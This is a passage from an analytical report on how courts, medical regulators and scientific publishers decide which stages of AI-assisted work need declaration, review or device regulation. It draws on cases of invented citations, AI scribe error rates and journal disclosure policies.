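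The group took a similar approach to disclosure, the stage at which each side gives the other the documents that bear on the case. Lawyers use AI to search collections too large for people to read. The interim report accepts that this involves "a much-reduced level of human oversight", because people test the tool first but may not review its final selection. The group still saw no pressing need for a declaration, partly because it knew of no dispute that had required a judge to intervene. The lack of such disputes is weak evidence that little goes wrong. Unlike a false citation, which an opponent can look up, a relevant email that is never handed over may be one the opponent does not know exists.

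### Why witnesses and experts are different

A judge can look up a case that a lawyer cites but has no similar way to check a witness's memory, so English rules require a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. If AI changes a homeowner's "I think the roof was leaking by March" to "The roof was leaking by March", the sentence reads better but loses the doubt, and the homeowner might sign it without noticing.

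The interim report proposed a stage-based rule for trial statements, under which the lawyer would declare that AI had not been used to generate the content. The proposal covered rephrasing and the other changes that New South Wales forbids, in almost the same words.

The final report moved the declaration from the lawyer to the witness and changed what triggers it. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) quotes the working group as focusing on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". Carolino notes in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026) that the declaration wouldn't rule out any particular tool. A witness could therefore use AI to correct her spelling and still sign the declaration, provided the AI didn't change the content. Statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves need no new declaration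 unless the lawyer is giving evidence as a witness of fact.

This trigger is close to the EU's test of material influence on a decision, except that it concerns a document's content. It fits the rule's purpose better than a list of tasks would. It also requires the witness to judge what she would have written without the AI, which may be hard to know.

Experts may use AI, because their evidence is opinion based on a method, and AI can be a proper part of that method. But the court needs to know enough about the method to test it. In a survey of 525 expert witnesses that the training company Bond Solon published in November 2025, 20% said they had used AI in that role. The working group at first doubted that experts should always have to disclose using AI for research or to extract material from long documents. But it also thought undisclosed use could put opposing experts on an unequal footing.

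Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the group's deputy chair, has since suggested that the experts' declaration might contain an account of the method, confirmation that AI was appropriate for the purpose and, in exceptional cases, the name of the tool, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026). She urged experts to start disclosing their AI use now, including any that indirectly influences their evidence, which would cover a good deal of research.

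Without such a rule, a court can lose the benefit of expert evidence, as happened in a recent family case, *Cornwall Council v M* (2026). An independent social worker instructed as an expert used Microsoft Copilot to help produce an assessment of the parents, assessments of relatives who might care for the children and a further report. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and couldn't give the evidence much weight. The social worker had used Copilot at the drafting stage, when they should have been forming a professional opinion, and they were best placed to prevent the problem. An early declaration wouldn't have made Copilot's assessment the social worker's own, but it might have let the parties question the method, or find another expert, before the hearing.

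### Transcription and the missing recording

The interim report leaves transcription out of the AI uses that must be declared because it "does not generate substantive content". Lawyers have long written down what witnesses tell them, as the general English rule allows, so recording the same words by machine seemed unobjectionable. No general rule requires the lawyer to check the machine's transcript.

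Some transcription tools, however, generate content. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that they use language models to fill gaps left by silence or poor audio. This makes the transcript read smoothly but increases the risk of fabrications. Some tools then delete the recording within 30 days. If a social worker's notes record that a mother spoke of suicide and she denies it, the family court may have no recording to settle the matter. A parent who did say something damaging can also deny it once the recording is gone.

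Lefley was writing about social workers, and the risk is smaller for a civil witness statement because the witness reads and signs it. But a witness may not remember her exact words from an interview three months earlier, and an invented detail that fits the story is easy to accept. The working group recognized part of the problem when it observed that, without a duty to keep notes or audio of the interview, statements prepared with AI could be misleading. A duty to keep the recording would let someone check the statement against it if a dispute arose, which a declaration that AI transcribed the interview wouldn't.

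### What it means for AI to influence a witness

According to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, lawyers fear that the word "influenced" in the Council's proposal could cover even routine preparation and research. Suppose that, before meeting her lawyer, the homeowner asks a chatbot why roofs leak. It mentions badly fitted flashing, the metal strip that seals a roof's joints, and she writes in her statement that the flashing "looked loose". She chose every word herself, but she might not have mentioned the flashing without the chatbot.

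She can sign the declaration on a narrow reading, because AI didn't help write the statement, but not on a broad one, because AI affected what she said. The working group's aim that evidence should be in the witness's own words supports the narrow reading. Its other aim, to protect the integrity of the evidence, gives some support to the broad one.

Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"* reports that, during the consultation, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers agreed that trial statements should be in the witness's own words, with AI limited to basic functions such as grammar. But it was concerned about requiring a declaration, because AI may have generated the documents that witnesses rely on. An injured worker who checks a date in an AI-written medical note may not know that AI wrote it, so she could honestly make a false declaration.

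AI can also affect evidence after the witness has signed a statement. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) describes a case in which the complainant had prepared for court with AI-generated documents. A declaration about how a statement was written may not cover this kind of later preparation. Cross-examination might reveal it if the other side knows to ask. *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the working group was still considering whether cross-examination and the existing statement of truth were enough.

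In *R v Gibson*, by contrast, the influence was obvious once the court learned of it. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes how a police officer gave Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for the "most impactful" personal statement possible, with the stated goal of securing the highest sentence. The statement drew on what the victim had said, so a source check might have found support for every fact. The distortion, which the officer had asked for, entered at the drafting stage through emphasis and tone, and the sentencing judge would have struggled to detect it from the text.

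The Council's recommendations cover only civil cases. But a similar declaration in criminal cases would have forced the officer to reveal the use of Copilot or let a false declaration go to court. The declaration would have been more useful here than for a false citation, which anyone can look up. Limiting the definition of influence to AI that supplies or changes the statement's content would cover *Gibson* and still let the homeowner sign.

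### False citations and where they came from

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known count of court cases involving material that AI invented. His database listed more than 700 decisions in December 2025. Each decision is one entry, even if it concerns 18 false cases. He includes a decision only if the court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so an opponent's accusation isn't enough. Besides nonexistent cases, the database covers false quotations and misdescriptions of real cases. It includes filings by people without lawyers as well as by professionals.

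The count therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. It can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. It also can't show whether declarations work, because a court that requires them may look harder for false citations and so add more entries than a court that doesn't. Individual cases give a better idea of what a declaration could have changed.

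In *Kohls v Ellison*, a dispute over Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, the state relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. Two of the academic articles he cited didn't exist, and the court excluded his evidence in January 2025. Mosby's *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* presents the exclusion as a warning to other experts. Hancock explained that he had left placeholders for references in his draft and that OpenAI's GPT-4o had filled them with invented ones. The mistake therefore entered during drafting, although it looked like a research error. Hancock or the state's lawyers could have caught it by looking up the articles, but it was the other side's lawyers who noticed.

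From the Council's proposed declaration, the state's lawyers would have learned that AI had helped write the report, which might have prompted them to check it. But the declaration couldn't have pointed them to the false references, because Hancock didn't know they were false. He had already signed under penalty of perjury, and that hadn't made him check. Looking up each reference would have exposed the error in minutes, as it would for invented references in a research paper.

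In *Shahid v Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge refused a woman's request to reopen her divorce in an order that relied on two cases that didn't exist. Her former husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as lawyers often do in American courts. When she appealed, the same lawyer filed a brief with 11 more citations that were either invented or irrelevant. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

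The appeal judges could only suspect that AI was responsible. If it was, the false cases entered the draft order during the lawyer's research or drafting, and the trial judge's signature then gave them authority. The lawyer, her opponent and the judge could each have looked the cases up before the judge signed. A declaration on the draft order might have made the judge more careful, but the judge already had a strong reason to check it, because one side had written it. A rule like the Texas one might not have applied, since a draft order isn't a brief.

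Judges' own staff have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Neals's opinion in a securities case contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. An intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy and without telling him. Wingate's order, which temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs in schools, named people who had nothing to do with the case. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order from material in the court's file. Both judges told Senator Chuck Grassley that the rulings had gone out before the usual review.

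The errors in Neals's opinion therefore began with research, while those in Wingate's order arose when the clerk condensed the file and drafted the order. The judges' usual checks could have caught both. None of the three court designs would have required a declaration, because they apply only to people who file documents, not to the court itself. An internal disclosure rule might have helped Wingate, whose clerk could have marked the draft as AI-assisted. It would probably have helped Neals less, because the intern was already hiding the AI use. Wingate has since required a second person to review each draft with printed copies of the cited cases attached, a check that doesn't depend on anyone admitting to using AI.

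England's judges have set their own rule based on the stage of work. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that, under a position statement from October 2026, they may use AI to support their work but not to replace judicial decision-making. The same rule wouldn't have prevented the error in either American ruling, because neither error came from a judge asking AI to decide the case.

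## Deciding which AI tasks in medicine need control

Hospitals use the same kind of transcription tool that worries family lawyers in England. An AI scribe, which British officials call ambient voice technology, records a conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it and usually writes the clinical note. Medical regulators can control the tool itself as well as the people who use it, but they can control the tool only if it counts as a medical device, which its maker must register or have certified. In Britain, the dispute over AI scribes has been about which tasks make them medical devices.

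### How the British line moved

In April 2025 NHS England, which runs England's National Health Service, issued guidance that distinguished transcribing from summarizing. The guidance, quoted in HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), described tools that only produce transcripts as "likely not medical devices" and tools that summarize with generative AI as likely to be devices. In June, according to SSLMCs, a group of committees representing family doctors, NHS England announced that any scribe that summarizes consultations must have at least Class I status, the lowest class of medical device. Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) quotes NHS England's warning that hospitals, practices or individual clinicians would be liable if they used a tool that didn't comply.

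Class I requires little of makers. They register the product and declare for themselves that it meets the rules, and only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body. Even so, *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of scribes available to British clinicians in November 2025, found that only nine of the 118 products it identified explicitly claimed Class I status.

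NHS England was meanwhile urging hospitals to buy AI scribes. Its web page *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* cites a planning framework that directs NHS organizations to deploy them "at pace". The page also links to a registry, available since January 2026, of suppliers that certify their own compliance. Suppliers needed Class I registration to join, according to the Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors.

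On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Under this guidance, transcribing a consultation, summarizing it, drafting letters and suggesting clinical codes for a clinician to review do not by themselves make a tool a medical device. NHS England revised its own guidance at the same time to match. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *AVT* (2026), calls the MHRA's position a clarification, because the regulations date from 2002 and nobody has amended them for scribes. But for a hospital that had followed NHS England's 2025 instructions, the classification had changed for two stages of work, since summarizing and drafting no longer made a tool a medical device by themselves.

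The answer covers only Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, and Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* notes that the EU has not yet given a definitive view on scribes.

### What turns a scribe into a medical device

The MHRA uses nine examples to show where it draws the line. Example 2 is a scribe that summarizes a consultation. The clinician can correct the summary before saving it to the patient's record, and the tool isn't meant to add anything that the clinician and patient didn't discuss. The MHRA regards this as help with an administrative task, so the tool is not a medical device. It compares the scribe to software that summarizes a meeting of clinical experts. That summary may be valuable for treating a patient, but documenting a meeting isn't a medical purpose.

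Example 7 is a scribe with identical functions, but its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", which makes it a medical device. The two scribes could make the same mistakes. They differ in intended purpose, which British law judges by what the maker states in its labels, instructions and advertising. This makes some sense, because a doctor who believes that a summary guides diagnosis may rely on it more. But it also means that a maker can take its product out of device law by changing how it describes the product.

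The MHRA has tried to make that harder. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't exempt a product if its maker implies a medical use elsewhere. In Example 6, a summary tool offers optional "generated insights" that include possible diagnoses, and it is a device despite its on-screen warning. The MHRA also limits what counts as suggesting a code. A tool may offer the code for asthma if the doctor said "asthma", but it may not deduce asthma from talk of wheezing at night.

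Example 8 is an agent that writes up the consultation, saves the result to the patient's record without a clinician's review, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. It is a device because it makes judgments and takes actions that a clinician would otherwise make or oversee. Because this agent both files notes and orders tests without review, the example leaves open how the MHRA would treat a scribe that only filed its notes without review. Bristows thinks such a scribe would probably be a device too, since it is hard to describe software as assisting a clinician when no clinician is involved.

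If so, human review is part of what keeps a scribe outside device law. All five of the MHRA's examples of non-devices involve a clinician who reviews the output. The European Commission interprets the AI Act differently, holding that an official's approval can't change what a system is for. The MHRA's test, though, concerns the review that the maker intends, so a scribe sold for use with review remains exempt even if doctors approve its notes without reading them.

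Fabrications don't change a scribe's status either. The MHRA accepts that generative AI sometimes produces output outside its intended purpose, including made-up information, and holds that this doesn't in itself create a new purpose. If a scribe adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, the product has malfunctioned, but it is still a summarizer. The MHRA expects makers to reduce this risk through design before relying on warnings. Bristows points out that the agency has no jurisdiction over software that isn't a device, so how it could enforce that expectation is unclear.

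### Who answers for a bad summary

The Royal College of Physicians objected that scribes do more than take notes. It called them "inference machines" because a tool that writes a summary has to select what is important enough to include. The same difficulty arose with the 38 pages in the benefits file. The college also warned that similar tools could face different rules because they are marketed differently, as Examples 2 and 7 confirm, and that responsibility for omissions would fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals.

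Other doctors and patient advocates complained that clinicians must now judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. One of their concerns is lossy compression, in which the tool discards sound it treats as unimportant before transcribing the rest. If a quiet remark is discarded, it will be missing from both the transcript and the summary, so comparing the two won't reveal the loss.

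Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, gave the agency's reasons in National Health Executive's *MHRA and NHS England clarify rules for AI clinical scribes*. Hospitals and suppliers had asked where the line was, and he expected a clear answer to speed up the use of lower-risk tools that leave clinicians more time for patients. Tools that support diagnosis or treatment would keep their regulatory protections. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the trade body techUK also welcomed the clarity.

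Some evidence supports the promised benefit. NHS England cites a study it sponsored in which clinicians using scribes spent 23.5% more of their appointments interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. That saves less than two minutes in a 20-minute appointment, and a clinician could easily spend longer comparing each note with the full transcript.

The change also removed less protection than the objections might suggest. Class I status had never required an outside body to test a scribe. Version 3 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* still expects organizations that adopt a scribe to assign a clinical safety officer, write a safety case with a log of hazards and audit the notes for accuracy. Users must review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology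 products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, asks hospital boards to make sure that staff know about this responsibility and that someone is clearly accountable for it.

Makers of exempt scribes escape the duties that device law imposes after a sale, such as monitoring the product's performance and reporting serious incidents to the regulator. As with the benefits tool, the maker could notice a pattern of omissions across its customers, while a single hospital may find one or two and blame the doctor who approved the note.

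Weak incident reporting is one reason the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which examines risks to patients in England, is investigating the use of scribes in hospitals. HSSIB announced the investigation on 6 August 2026. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the effects on safety, and that systems for reporting AI-related incidents may not be mature enough to reveal new risks. HSSIB will examine how scribes have contributed, or could contribute, to harm and who is accountable for their safety. Its report is due in summer 2027, a year after the MHRA set its boundary.

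### How often the notes are wrong

The best breakdown of errors by type comes from Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Several of them worked for the company behind TORTUS, a scribe that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London has tested. The team had language models write 450 notes from consultation transcripts, using 18 combinations of models and instructions. Doctors then compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

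| Error | How often | Major errors | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement in the note | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 84 | 19 |
| Omission from the conversation | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) | 286 | 64 |

The percentages look small because they are rates per sentence. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so there were roughly two unsupported statements for every five notes. There were nearly four omissions per note. Most omissions were minor, as they should be in a summary, whereas 44% of the unsupported statements were major. Omissions still accounted for more than three times as many major errors because they were so much more common.

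About 43% of the unsupported statements were invented outright. Another 30% turned a statement into its opposite, for example by recording a symptom that the patient had denied, and the rest gave a wrong context or cause. So more than half distorted something that somebody did say. The overall rates are averages across experimental versions, some of them worse than a company would sell, and changing the instructions considerably reduced major errors. For a rule-maker, the figures are therefore better evidence about the mix of errors than about the error rate of any current scribe.

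AI-written hospital discharge summaries have similar problems, but doctors also make mistakes when they write them without AI. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), Williams and colleagues had 22 doctors judge two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one by a doctor and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. The AI's summaries contained 2.91 errors on average and the doctors' 1.82. The reviewers still gave the two sets similar marks for overall quality, and found the AI's summaries more concise but less comprehensive. They rated the potential for harm as low in both, though higher for the AI's.

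The similarity in overall marks suggests that relying on final review is risky. A summary with more errors can read just as well as one with fewer, and an omission usually makes the summary shorter and clearer.

Evidence from real clinics is consistent with these results but less precise. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025), a randomized trial with 238 doctors in California, compared two commercial scribes with ordinary note-taking. The doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred occasionally, with omissions among the most common. The trial recorded one mild safety event. Because doctors reported the errors themselves, the results can't include any they missed.

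Unlike the benefits officer, clinicians were in the room, so they can compare the note with their own memory of the conversation. This advantage makes the MHRA's reliance on review more reasonable than it would be for a file that nobody has read. But the advantage shrinks if the clinician signs 15 notes at the end of the day, and later readers who weren't in the room don't have it.

### From a note to a prescription

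In this invented but realistic case, a 71-year-old man with high blood pressure sees a hospital specialist. He already takes a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more water. The specialist decides to add ramipril, another common blood pressure drug. As the man is leaving, he mentions that he buys ibuprofen at the supermarket and takes it every day for his knee. The specialist tells him to stop taking the ibuprofen, because the three drugs together can damage the kidneys.

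The scribe summarizes the consultation accurately, except that it leaves out the ibuprofen and the advice. That exchange was short, came after the main discussion and sounded like small talk. The specialist reads the note two hours later, after seeing six more patients. Every sentence in it is true, so she approves it. The scribe then uses the note to draft a letter to the man's family doctor. The letter includes a list of his prescribed medicines and a request to start ramipril.

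The family doctor has no reason to doubt the letter. Her prescribing software checks new drugs against the patient's recorded medicines, but it gives no warning because nobody has recorded the ibuprofen. She prescribes ramipril. The patient has forgotten the advice and keeps taking ibuprofen. Two weeks later, a routine blood test shows that his kidneys are working less well.

The error began when the AI summarized the consultation. It spread because the letter and the prescribing software relied on the note being complete, and the family doctor assumed it was. The specialist had the best chance of noticing the error, since she had heard the remark. Checking the note against the transcript would have revealed it, but a final review of the letter almost certainly would not have. The man could have caught it if he had been sent a copy of the letter and asked to check the list of medicines. The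 blood test detected the harm because it measured his kidney function and didn't depend on what anyone had written.

Under the MHRA's examples, neither writing the note nor drafting the letter makes this scribe a medical device. Patients have also been harmed by poor hospital communication without AI. Clinical Services Journal's *Investigation finds patients suffer harm as electronic communications fail* describes an earlier HSSIB investigation into hospitals' electronic discharge summaries. Important information about diagnoses, medicines and follow-up care was often late, incomplete or missing.

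### Notes and decisions in Illinois therapy

Illinois has one of the clearest stage-based rules in healthcare, though it covers only therapy. The state's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law in August 2025. It applies to licensed professionals such as psychologists, counselors and social workers, but its definition excludes physicians. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

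| Use of AI | Examples | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | Scheduling, billing, messages about logistics | The professional keeps full responsibility |
| Supplementary support | Therapy notes, analysis of anonymized progress data, lists of referrals | The professional keeps full responsibility and reviews data analysis; recorded or transcribed sessions also need written notice and consent |
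| Recommendations and treatment plans | A proposed course of therapy | A licensed professional must review and approve them |
| Therapeutic decisions and communication | Deciding independently, counseling a client, detecting emotions | Forbidden |

To meet the consent requirement, the professional must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and the client must actively agree. Accepting general terms of use isn't enough, and the client can withdraw consent later. These rules give the client control over the recording, but they don't make the note accurate.

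To ensure accuracy, the act relies on the professional's "full responsibility". It expressly requires review of treatment plans and some data analysis, but not of therapy notes, even though a plan may depend on them. One social worker found that a transcription tool had recorded suicidal thoughts in a client who never mentioned them. A later treatment plan could respond sensibly to such a false record, and a professional who reviewed the plan's reasoning might not notice the error.

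The boundaries between the classes are also not always clear. The act defines administrative support as tasks that "do not involve communication", but then includes drafting general communications about logistics. It is even harder to tell how the ban on detecting emotions applies to notes. A scribe that records "the client said she felt anxious" is reporting speech, while one that writes "the client was anxious" because of her tone of voice appears to be detecting an emotion, even though both sentences could appear in the same place in the same note.

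The act's ban on AI counseling clients is easier to justify. Part of the act's stated purpose is to ensure that qualified people deliver therapy, and that reason would remain even if an AI never made a mistake. As with the witness's own words in court, the rule-maker wants to protect the stage of work itself.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a clinic, hospital or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write a message about a patient's health must state in the message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of a recorded voice message. Messages about appointments, billing and other clerical matters don't need it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed this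 duty as existing law in August 2026.

The duty to give notice does not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The AI's stage is drafting in both cases, so the duty depends on the combination of AI drafting, clinical content and no human review. This gives clinics a reason to have a provider read the messages, and it spares patients a warning on text that a professional has taken responsibility for.

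The exemption protects patients only as well as the review does, and the act doesn't define review. A nurse who checks a message for tone and sense without opening the patient's chart has arguably read and reviewed it. In an experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors missed many of the errors planted by researchers. Patients may also check a reviewed message less carefully, because nothing in it shows that AI wrote the first draft.

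This removes a useful check, since patients know things that aren't in the chart. The man with high blood pressure could have corrected a message that listed his medicines without ibuprofen. The California rule would not cover the faulty letter anyway, because the notice duty applies only to communications with patients and the hospital sent the letter to another doctor.

### When American decision support is not a device

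The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows unregulated software to come closer to the clinical decision than the MHRA does. Under federal law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's current nonbinding guidance, interprets these criteria. The agency issued it on 29 January to replace a version three weeks old.

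Under the criteria, the software can't analyze medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat. It must work with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as symptoms or test results. It must support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

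A recommendation for a particular patient can therefore fall outside device law. The FDA's example is software that ranks treatments for a heart rhythm disorder already diagnosed by another clinician. If the software recommends a single treatment because only one is clinically appropriate, the FDA still regards that function as a device, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against it, provided the other criteria are met. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't explained how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate.

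The FDA can treat software for similar tasks differently. Software that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a report with a recommended diagnosis can benefit from this leniency. If it also analyzes the image to produce the findings, the FDA regulates it as a device. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can benefit too, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. A doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning, and the FDA warns that urgency makes people rely too much on automated suggestions.

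This uses human review more carefully than simply requiring a clinician's signature. The FDA asks whether the clinician has the time and information to disagree. It recommends that the software identify its inputs, explain its method and validation in plain language, and point out missing data. In some cases, developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation. But the criterion is based on what the software is intended to enable, so a tool can meet it even if many clinicians accept its advice without checking it.

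Reviewing the basis of a recommendation also wouldn't catch the ibuprofen error, because the family doctor can trace the recommendation only as far back as the record, and the error occurred before that. Software that warns about drug interactions is one of the FDA's own examples of decision support that isn't a device. It could show her every medicine it had checked and explain its rules perfectly, and she would still find nothing wrong. It could report that an expected entry was missing, but it wouldn't report the ibuprofen, because nobody expected it to be there.

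Scribes themselves are mostly outside the FDA's control. A tool that only transcribes clinical notes would probably not be a device, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a research organization in Washington. Covington adds that the FDA has treated some software that helps with clinical documentation as administrative support, which doesn't have to meet the four criteria, but the firm finds it unclear how far that category extends. A decision tool that is judged on whether doctors can check its work could therefore take its input from a scribe that isn't.

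In August 2026 the FDA began to consider another approach for generative AI that does count as a device. Its discussion paper, which the agency announced in a press release that month, sets out a possible framework with two scales. One measures clinical significance (Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*). The other measures how independently the software acts, from giving information that doesn't direct any action to acting fully autonomously (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The FDA also asked whether agents need extra oversight because they work through several steps and leave people fewer opportunities for review (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and the paper doesn't change any policy.

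Two scales would separate how much the AI does alone from how much harm a mistake could do, which a stage-based rule treats as one question. The specialist's scribe would score low for independence because it only supplied information for a doctor to approve. Its score for clinical significance would depend on whether the assessor considered the note alone or the prescriptions other doctors would base on it.

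## Deciding what researchers must disclose and check

The advice doctors follow when prescribing comes largely from published research, and researchers now use AI at almost every step of their work. Journal editors see only the finished manuscript, so journals and conferences rely mostly on authors to declare what AI did. They hold authors responsible for the result whether or not they declare it.

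### What the rules require for each task

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, authors disclose AI use when they submit a paper. They report help with writing in the acknowledgments, and AI use for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. Two large publishers' policies, Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* and Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, are more detailed. In machine learning, much of the important work appears at conferences, and one of the largest is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists 28 tasks, requiring authors to disclose AI use for 12 and encouraging disclosure for the other 16.

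| Use of AI | ICMJE | Elsevier | Springer Nature | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language editing | Declare | Basic grammar and spelling exempt; declare substantive changes to sentences | Declare | Declaration recommended |
| Drafting text | Declare | Declare; no sections without a real contribution from the author | Declare; no whole manuscripts | Declaration recommended |
| Finding literature | Declare | Declare if AI selected, generated or edited references | Declare and verify | Declaration recommended |
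| Analyzing data | Describe in methods | Describe in methods | Describe in methods | Declaration required for cleaning data and interpreting results |
| Making figures | Describe in methods | Diagrams and charts allowed with disclosure; no changes to primary images | AI-generated images generally not allowed | Declaration recommended |
| Peer review | Follow the journal's policy and disclose | Private tools and supporting tasks only; disclose | Secure tools and supporting tasks only; disclose | Disclose and hand in the original assessment |

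Elsevier's rules on figures have the clearest reasoning. Authors may use AI to draw a flow chart, because the chart only illustrates an idea. They may use it to plot a graph if the graph comes directly from the data by a method others can repeat. They may not use it to alter a microscope image, even to adjust the brightness, because the image is itself the evidence and nobody could reconstruct the original from the altered version.

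The rules differ more on data. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) places data cleaning in its lowest risk class, along with polishing language, while ICLR requires authors to disclose it. ICLR has the better case, because an AI tool might remove patients with incomplete records from a trial. If those patients mostly dropped out because of side effects, the drug will look safer than it is.

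Springer Nature says it classifies AI uses by risk, "not by tool type". Green uses add no new intellectual content and are easy to verify or reverse. Amber uses may influence interpretation or emphasis, so authors must verify the output and disclose the use. Red uses, such as inventing data or handing a peer review to a language model, aren't allowed. The test is whether AI materially influenced the work, but the publisher illustrates each class with a list of tasks. An author who finds "data cleaning" under green is unlikely to ask whether the cleaning changed the result.

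NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, bases disclosure on AI's role in the research method. Its 2026 handbook requires authors to describe a language model if it is an important, original or non-standard part of their method. They needn't mention editing or basic help with code. For position papers, which argue for a view, NeurIPS (2026) was much stricter. A person had to write substantially all of the text, and AI could be used only for copy-editing and similar changes.

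### A shared vocabulary with a gap in it

STM, an association of scientific publishers, tried to create common terms for these rules. Its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) divides AI use into nine classes: language editing, drafting, translation, illustrations, the presentation of data, charts of results, the presentation of code, gathering references, and passing off AI output as original data. Each publisher decides which uses to allow and which ones authors must disclose. STM's 2023 guidelines recommended no disclosure for language editing and a ban on passing off AI output as original data.

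The classification covers only the preparation of manuscripts, so it leaves out AI used in the research itself. As a result, it treats similar literature searches differently. It covers using AI to find articles for the reference list but not using AI to find articles that might help plan the experiment, although the second search could influence the whole study and the first might add only one reference. Knowledgespeak's *Global Reporting Standard for AI disclosure in research consultation opens* describes a follow-up project that will consult more widely on how to report AI use.

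Disclosure rules have been moving in opposite directions. ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model for its 2026 conference, but many items on its current list are voluntary. Springer Nature used to exempt AI-assisted copy-editing from disclosure but now says that authors should declare it. Enago's *Springer AI Guidelines* (2026), a guide by an editing company, still listed the exemption on 30 March 2026.

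### Which help a reviewer may accept

Peer reviewers are outside experts who advise an editor on whether to publish. The rules on their use of AI are meant to keep manuscripts confidential and to ensure that a person judges the work. An unpublished manuscript pasted into a public chatbot may end up with the company that runs it.

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let authors and reviewers choose between two policies on the use of language models in peer review. Policy A barred reviewers from using them at all. Policy B let reviewers use a model to explain a concept, find related work or polish the finished review, but not to summarize the paper, list its weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. The European Commission, by contrast, treats a neutral summary of an asylum interview as mere preparation. ICML expects reviewers to read the whole paper, and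 a summary would make it easy to skip parts of it.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use AI to write or edit any part of a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchange with the model. Senior organizers can then compare the two texts to see whether AI changed the reviewer's judgment as well as the English. For example, it did if the reviewer wrote "I was not convinced by the second experiment" and the polished version calls that experiment "fundamentally flawed".

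### Fabricated references in published papers

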